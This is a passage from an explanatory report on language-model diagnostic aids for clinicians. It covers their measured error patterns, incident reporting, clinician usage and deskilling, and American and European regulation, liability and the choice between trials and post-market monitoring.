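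The team then specified in the prompts how much worse one error was than the other, using 11 ratios and three wordings. A model should answer "high" more readily the worse a miss is relative to a false alarm. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording followed this pattern. Both were larger models given the original wording, and both models failed when the team paraphrased it. Measurements inside the models showed that they encoded both the patient's risk and which error was worse, but usually did not combine the two correctly.

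These models date from 2024 and had to answer without intermediate reasoning, so newer ones may do better. The test also used eight coded measurements per patient rather than a clinical note. Hospitals still can't assume that a model will err on the side of caution. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, a tool for patients, made the opposite error and failed to direct some serious cases to emergency care. It is safer for the model to estimate the risk and the hospital to set the threshold, provided somebody has checked the estimates.

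### Longer lists and extra tests

Developers can reduce dangerous omissions by making models list more diagnoses. In *Green Shielding*, the resulting lists included more of the cannot-miss conditions but were much longer and less useful. *Synthetic Hospital* found the same trade-off. The models that caught the most diagnoses also suggested more wrong ones.

A long list of suggested diagnoses can harm patients if doctors test for everything on it. In the brain MRI study, the tool listed an average of 7.6 possible diagnoses per case. If a doctor tests for seven conditions that the patient doesn't have, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Each false positive may lead to a scan, a biopsy or an unneeded drug.

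Evidence is mixed on whether computer-suggested diagnoses lead doctors to order more tests. ISABEL's users barely increased their testing, while QMR's users planned an extra test in about a third of cases. In Nigeria, a language model's feedback led health workers to request urine and blood tests that came back negative. These studies are too small and varied to predict how a current model would affect testing in a hospital.

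Overdiagnosis occurs when a test correctly finds a disease that would never have troubled the patient. Nobody can identify it in an individual patient who receives treatment. To measure it, researchers would have to follow large groups of patients diagnosed with and without a program for years, and none of the trials of diagnostic programs described so far did this. Benchmarks may encourage overdiagnosis. NOHARM's physicians rated medical harm but not cost, and many wasteful actions fell into an "uncertain" category that counts little toward the score.

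### What incident reports can show

Incident reports could show whether these faults have injured anyone, but no well-documented injury caused by a language model's diagnostic suggestion to a clinician seems to have been published. One documented error involved a tool that summarises records. *Fortune* reported in July 2025 that a London patient without diabetes was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary had put the diagnosis in his record. A health service representative blamed human error, saying that a staff member had noticed the mistake but saved the wrong version.

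In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE, and hospitals can report other incidents confidentially to patient safety organisations. In Britain, the medicines and devices regulator runs the Yellow Card scheme, and the NHS has its own service for recording patient safety events. These systems work best when a device visibly fails, but a list of suggested diagnoses looks no different when the right one is missing.

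The lack of incident reports is very weak evidence of safety. Before anyone can report a case, they have to discover that the diagnosis was wrong, know that the doctor consulted a program, and conclude that its advice contributed. Suppose people discover half of the wrong diagnoses, know about the program in a fifth of those cases, blame its advice in a third of those, and report a tenth of those. Only one case in 300 would be reported. The real proportions are unknown, but hundreds of injuries could go unreported without unusual secrecy.

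### How many clinicians use language models

Wu and colleagues cite a figure of 66% for American physicians' use of language models. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, the same percentage of physicians reported using AI of any kind, including software that drafts notes. Barish and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 12% of physicians reported using AI for diagnosis, and they expect that the share has risen since free tools became available.

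British general practitioners gave similar answers when Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 of them in early 2024 for *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*. A fifth used generative AI tools at work. Of these doctors, 29% used the tools to write documentation and 28% to get possible diagnoses, so about 6% of all respondents used them for diagnosis.

More recent figures suggest heavier use but are less representative. Of the 101 physicians in the NOHARM trial in 2026, 47 used AI daily or often and two never did. They had volunteered for a study of AI, and some were recruited through social media. Wu and colleagues cite an industry estimate that more than 100 million Americans received care in 2025 from a physician who had used a clinical AI tool. That figure includes patients whose own care never involved the tool.

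None of these figures separates the use of approved tools from doctors' use of public chatbots on their own phones. Hospitals can't audit advice they have no record of, so unapproved use is the least likely to appear in incident reports.

Even the 2024 figure is high enough for rare harms to matter. If 12% of the roughly one million physicians in the United States each asked a model about one diagnosis a week, they would make about 6.2 million queries a year. At the highest rate of serious injury compatible with the Kenyan trial, one in 1,560 consultations, about 4,000 patients would be injured each year. This shows how much harm a trial of that size could miss. It is not an estimate of actual injuries, since the true rate could be close to zero.

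### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from images, not text. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

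The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so the software may not have caused all of it. Spotting a growth on video is a different skill from reasoning about a written case, and doctors may lose the two skills at different rates.

Comparable evidence on text tools seems to be missing. Researchers would need to measure clinicians' unaided diagnoses before they start using a tool and again months later, alongside a group that never used it. At Penda, some officers used AI Consult for 11 weeks and then worked without it in the 2026 trial, but the trial did not compare their unaided work before and after those weeks. They might have lost skill by relying on the alerts, or gained it by learning from them.

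### The harm that happens anyway

Clinicians working without a program also harm patients by missing diagnoses. In the Swiss study by Marx and colleagues, diagnostic errors harmed 43 of 347 medical inpatients, or about 124 per 1,000. A program that prevented a tenth of this harm would spare about 12 patients per 1,000, so it would do more harm than good only if it injured more than 12 others per 1,000 equally badly. An American study with similar methods found an error rate of 7%, compared with 15% in the Swiss study, which would roughly halve these numbers.

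No fault found in stress tests is known to injure patients at anything near that rate. But no trial has shown that a program prevents a tenth of the harm, and the Swiss trial of Isabel Pro found no difference in warning signs of poor diagnosis. If a program prevents very little harm, even rare injuries could outweigh its benefit.

The balance of benefit and harm also depends on where clinicians use the program. At Penda's clinics, treatment failed for about 2% of patients, and few of those were admitted to hospital or died. A program that prevented a tenth of these failures would help two patients per 1,000, often with a minor illness. One serious injury per 1,000 patients could cancel that benefit. On the Swiss wards, the same injury rate would cancel only a small part of the benefit from preventing a tenth of the harm.

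## What regulators, courts and journals require to be shown

American law lets a company sell software that suggests diagnoses to doctors without first showing a regulator that the suggestions are right, as long as the software meets four conditions. European law requires a certificate for most such software, but it usually doesn't require a trial showing that doctors diagnose better with it.

### Four conditions in American law

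The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads the law in a guidance document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
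2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

The first two conditions favour programs that read text. A radiologist's report counts as medical information, so a program can pick out "signs of pneumonia" from the report and remain exempt, whereas a program that looks for pneumonia in the X-ray itself is a device. Repeated measurements can also count as a pattern. One blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern.

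The third condition excludes tools for patients, as well as software meant to replace or direct a professional's judgement.

### What it takes to review the basis of advice

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. The explanation should cover the data the software is based on and the results of validation studies. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and warn of any that are missing.

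These are recommendations, and developers can meet the condition in other ways. Two of the FDA's examples of software that fails it suggest that it could be hard for a language model to meet. In one, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. The doctor can see a summary of its performance, but not which information it took from the record, which variables mattered most, or whether the developers tested it on separate data. In the other, a program ranks treatments for depression using published studies, but doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

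A language model that links each suggested diagnosis to a guideline could avoid the second program's fault but still have the first's. The guideline may state that lupus can inflame the heart without showing why the model ranked lupus above infection for this patient. A company that builds its tool on another company's model may also be unable to describe that model's training data.

The condition depends on what the software is intended to allow, and developers don't have to show that doctors catch wrong advice. The FDA says only that some developers may need to do usability testing. The physicians in Chanda's study could read the cited passages, but they often abandoned correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Giving doctors the chance to review advice is therefore a much weaker safeguard than showing that they review it well.

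### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) compares it with the 2022 version. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options to stay exempt from device rules. The FDA still reads the law this way, but it no longer intends to enforce those rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

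The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". In one of its examples, software may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In practice, that judgment may be left to the software. If a program had offered only pneumonia for the Swiss patient with clots in the lungs, its answer would have looked as certain as a correct one.

JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains that the 2022 version also excluded urgent decisions under the third condition. The FDA now deals with urgency under the fourth, reasoning that a hurried clinician has no time to review the basis of the advice. The practical result is the same. Covington does not consider the revision a fundamental deregulatory shift, and notes that the guidance barely addresses AI, although the FDA announced it as focused on AI.

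The FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices a day after the first release, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. No later guidance seems to have replaced the January document. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images, but the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

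### A list of diagnoses and an urgent alert

The four conditions treat two of the commonest kinds of diagnostic tool very differently:

| Condition | Ranked list of diagnoses with sources | Urgent sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met, if it uses notes, reports and single results | Not met, if it analyses hourly measurements |
| Uses medical information | Met | Depends on the same point |
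| Recommends without directing | Met | Not met: it gives a specific warning |
| Basis open to review | Depends on what the developer discloses | Not met: there is too little time |
| Likely status | Not a device | Device |

The FDA does not intend to regulate software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a professional to review, but it does regulate software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm. COMPOSER-LLM, which rescored emergency patients every hour, resembles the second kind.

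Many tools fall between these examples. The FDA treats a program as a device if it uses written ECG reports and blood results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. A general list of diagnoses for emergency patients with chest pain would often include a heart attack too. Covington notes that the FDA has not said when a decision becomes time-critical, and many of the diagnoses doctors most need to catch are urgent.

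The FDA does not always require a trial, even for a device. Developers of many moderate-risk devices only have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to MedTech Dive, by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The language models that American doctors consult about diagnoses have therefore reached them without FDA authorisation. Some are built to fit the exemption, and others are general chatbots, which the FDA doesn't currently oversee.

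Hospitals also build tools for their own use, as the teams in San Diego and Wisconsin did. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks such systems should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

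### Certification in Europe

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer can then apply the CE mark and sell the software.

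European guidance on software divides the clinical evidence into three parts. For a program that suggests a diagnosis of pneumonia, the manufacturer would have to show that the findings it uses are associated with pneumonia, that it processes them correctly, and that its output is clinically useful for the intended patients. The manufacturer can often rely on published research and tests on past records. The EU regulation generally requires a new clinical investigation only for implants and class III devices, with some exceptions. After launch, the manufacturer has to keep collecting clinical data and report serious incidents.

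Prof. Valmed, the language-model tool with retrieval, has had a class IIb CE mark since March 2025. About 18 months later, MedPage Today reported the randomised trial in which the tool made physicians faster but no more accurate. That finding is compatible with the certification, because a CE mark means that a product met the requirements for its stated purpose with acceptable risks, and those requirements do not include outperforming a doctor who uses a search engine.

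The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add to the duties set by the device rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI software counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, as most diagnostic decision support does. Manufacturers of high-risk software will have to meet requirements on data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy.

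Those duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new starting date for high-risk products such as medical devices as 2 August 2028. Some transparency duties start earlier. Providers of text-generating systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to meet the Act's requirements for generated text, but these requirements do not include checking whether a diagnosis is right.

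According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), manufacturers had wanted to meet AI requirements through the device rules alone. They got a narrower concession. The European Commission can set aside particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union. A separate December 2025 proposal to make the device rules the main framework was still pending when Taylor Wessing wrote.

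Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. Rules better suited to generative AI were still in development in October 2026, when British and American regulators discussed them at a conference, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Who answers for a wrong suggestion

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally has to prove that the care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused an injury. There is little case law on diagnostic suggestions from software, but under the usual principles, the software's advice probably would not settle whether the clinician was negligent. A clinician may be liable for following wrong advice if a competent clinician would have noticed the mistake, or for rejecting correct advice if a competent clinician would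 have acted on the same findings.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argue that this encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. That would waste much of the value of a second opinion.

Mock-jury experiments suggest that rejecting AI advice can be risky too. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended non-standard care, rejecting that advice gave no similar protection.

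In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleeding, compared with 50% if it had missed it too. Telling participants how often the system raised false alarms weakened the effect. Participants read short summaries alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The case involved a scan rather than clinical text, but a written alert in a patient's record could be equally damaging evidence.

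Doctors who fear such evidence may follow advice they doubt, or order a test to protect themselves. Alert logs could add to the pressure. The physicians who reviewed red alerts from the Kenyan trial did not consider most of the officers' responses justified, and a patient's lawyer could use that kind of record against a clinician in a lawsuit, even if most of the tool's other alerts had been useless.

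American provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). Clinical groups also named unclear liability as a barrier to AI adoption (Healthcare Innovation, *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*, 2026).

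The groups have a good case where a doctor cannot detect the fault, such as a model update that makes one disease drop off the list. Their case is weaker where the doctor ignored an obvious contradiction in the patient's notes. The FDA can impose duties on manufacturers, but malpractice is mostly governed by state law. The fourth condition of the exemption also gives developers a reason to present the doctor as the person who decides, which may help the developers in court.

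The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves some of the risk to manufacturers and explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. For products sold after that date, an injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Deciding whether a list of diagnoses is defective may still be hard, because even a good list will sometimes omit the right diagnosis.

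### What journals ask researchers to report

Many medical journals expect authors to follow a checklist for their type of study. Three apply to diagnostic tools:

| Checklist | Type of study | Examples of what authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Development or testing of language models | Model version and dates, prompts and settings, how people graded the answers |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use with clinicians and patients | Users' training, how far they followed advice, errors, changes made to the tool during the study |
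| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Software version, how staff selected and entered data, how the output fed into decisions, analysis of errors |

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. DECIDE-AI has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones, and TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items, some of which apply only to certain tasks.

Several of these items would help readers interpret the studies of hospital and clinic tools. DECIDE-AI asks for a description of changes like the one Penda made to its threshold for red alerts. An error analysis like the one CONSORT-AI requests would have helped show whether clinicians in Wisconsin were dismissing good opioid alerts or bad ones.

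The checklists set no minimum accuracy and do not require a control group in early studies, so a paper could satisfy every item while describing a tool that makes doctors' diagnoses worse. The main benefit of the checklists is that they make such a problem easier for readers to notice.

### Trials before use, or monitoring afterwards

The FDA's August paper raises the question of how much evidence should come before release. The agency proposes to judge generative AI partly by testing its competence, as medical boards do with clinicians. Its reason, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test in the traditional way.

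Under this approach, developers would first test the finished product on large sets of cases, then confirm the results in clinical settings. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists five methods in increasing order of rigour: tests on past records, silent operation in a live hospital, sessions with actors playing patients, review by clinicians, and prospective studies. Not every device would need a prospective study. The amount of evidence would depend on how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do.

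The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

The argument for running trials before a tool is widely used is that weaker studies have suggested benefits that trials did not confirm, as happened with ISABEL and AI Consult. It is also harder to find a comparison group or switch the tool off once everyone uses it routinely.

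Supporters of earlier use can point out that waiting for a trial can also harm patients. If a program would prevent some of the harm from diagnostic errors, patients treated without it during the trial would miss that benefit, and the trial might need tens of thousands of patients.

By the time a trial reports its results, the model it tested may be obsolete, as GPT-4o now is. This weakens conclusions about a tool's accuracy more than conclusions about how people use it. For example, clinicians who dismiss most alerts because they are busy may keep doing so even with a better model.

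Regulators can partly avoid the problem by approving a plan for later changes along with the first version. The FDA already accepts such plans for some AI devices. The plan states what the manufacturer may change and which tests each new version must pass. Planning is harder when another company supplies the model and can update it. The FDA is asking whether contracts or technical controls could help manufacturers detect such updates, and it says the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whichever model it uses.

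Monitoring, like trials, needs large numbers of patients. Suppose that 2% of patients normally have a bad outcome and a faulty update raises this to 2.5%. By the rule of thumb used for ISABEL, a hospital would need 16 × 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 0.005², or about 14,000 patients before the update and the same number after it, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A hospital with 10,000 such patients a year would take about 17 months after the update to reach that number, and the supplier might well have changed the model again by then. Fifty hospitals of that size could pool enough patients in about ten days, plus the time it takes for outcomes to appear.

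Pooling requires someone to collect the data, and hospitals don't want to do it. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked the FDA for monitoring standards aimed at vendors and developers. MedTech Dive reports that hospitals and medical groups think manufacturers should be responsible for monitoring, and that many hospitals lack the resources to do it. A manufacturer can compare many sites, but it needs the hospitals' records to learn which diagnoses were wrong, and it has a commercial interest in what the monitoring finds.

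Even with pooled data, comparing patients before and after an update has the weaknesses of any before-and-after study. Manufacturers could reduce these weaknesses by releasing each major update to a randomly chosen half of the hospitals first. The other half would provide a fair comparison for a few weeks, and their patients would not wait long for the newer model.
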